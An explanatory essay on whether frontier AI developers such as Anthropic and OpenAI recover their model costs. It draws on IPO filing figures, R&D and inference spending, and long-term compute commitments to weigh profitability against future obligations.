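A company can lose money even when every model it releases is profitable. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a model. The next year, the model brings in $900 million after the cost of serving it, while the developer spends $1.5 billion on a successor. The first model has made a $400 million profit, but the company loses $600 million that year. People who expect developers to recover their costs see the losses as investment in a growing business.

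Anthropic's figures give this view some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable, citing the $3.9 billion of cash it generated in the first half of 2026. Tully puts its adjusted operating income for the same period at $1.62 billion, excluding share-based pay and some other charges. That figure already deducts all R&D computing, including work on future models. Adding back the estimated $5.4 billion for R&D computing gives a surplus of about $7.0 billion from the models customers were using.

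Anthropic's expenses in 2025, apart from inference, also came to about $7.0 billion. On these assumptions, six months of sales recovered a year of development and other costs. If R&D took 30% of computing in 2026 instead of 60%, the surplus would be $4.3 billion and recovery would take about ten months. The calculation is rough because the 2025 figures come from press reports and some of the 2026 revenue came from models that Anthropic finished that year.

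OpenAI does worse on a similar test. Its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and half of its computing budget, about $8.3 billion, went to inference. The remaining $4.7 billion covered at most 60% of the $7.81 billion it had spent on R&D in 2024, even before marketing and administration costs. Revenue from paying customers and advertisers also has to cover inference for people who use OpenAI's products for free.

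Individual models can differ from the company average. At OpenAI's margin of about 36%, GPT-4.5 would have needed $1.1 billion in revenue to recover the estimated $390 million cost of its final training run. To earn that in the about five months before GPT-5, it would have had to bring in nearly a fifth of the company's revenue. It may have been worth building even if it earned less than that, because a developer can use a large model's outputs to train smaller ones.

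Sceptics can object that a developer has to keep paying for the next model. The best open-weight models trail the closed ones by about four months, so a company that stopped its research would soon be competing with hosts that offer similar models and have no training costs. Mowshowitz partly blames Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth on a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. If customers leave that quickly, research on the next model is a cost of keeping them, and the company's overall operating result is the better measure of profitability. By that measure, Anthropic and OpenAI both lost money over their latest reported periods.

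Anthropic's contracts make the objection more serious. The November update listed $895.4 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that about $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. Revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If the whole $70 billion became that year's compute expense, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue to keep its ratio of compute expense to revenue at the third-quarter level.

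Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion in seven contracts listed in the October prospectus was non-cancellable. Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment. Sacra puts the contracted revenue that the company has yet to earn at $13.8 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that fixed commitments could squeeze Anthropic's margins if demand slows.

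Anthropic is also using long contracts to cut costs. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), it is equipping data centres that other companies run, under a programme called Anthropic Direct, and will owe $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases. The company expects this capacity to replace the expensive short-term computing that led to its third-quarter loss. It will pay less for each chip but will have to keep paying even if customers leave.

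Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks Anthropic could easily meet its commitments if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its products is nearly saturated. He estimates that it needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue. The payment schedule supports this estimate, with about $378 billion due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $116 billion a year. At the third-quarter ratio, that would require about $200 billion in annual revenue.

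Anthropic has some time to get there, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But its models recovered their costs quickly while its revenue grew 14-fold in a year, and the company expects growth to slow, possibly significantly, according to Parekh. The case that its existing models have recovered their costs is therefore much stronger than the case that models trained under these contracts will.
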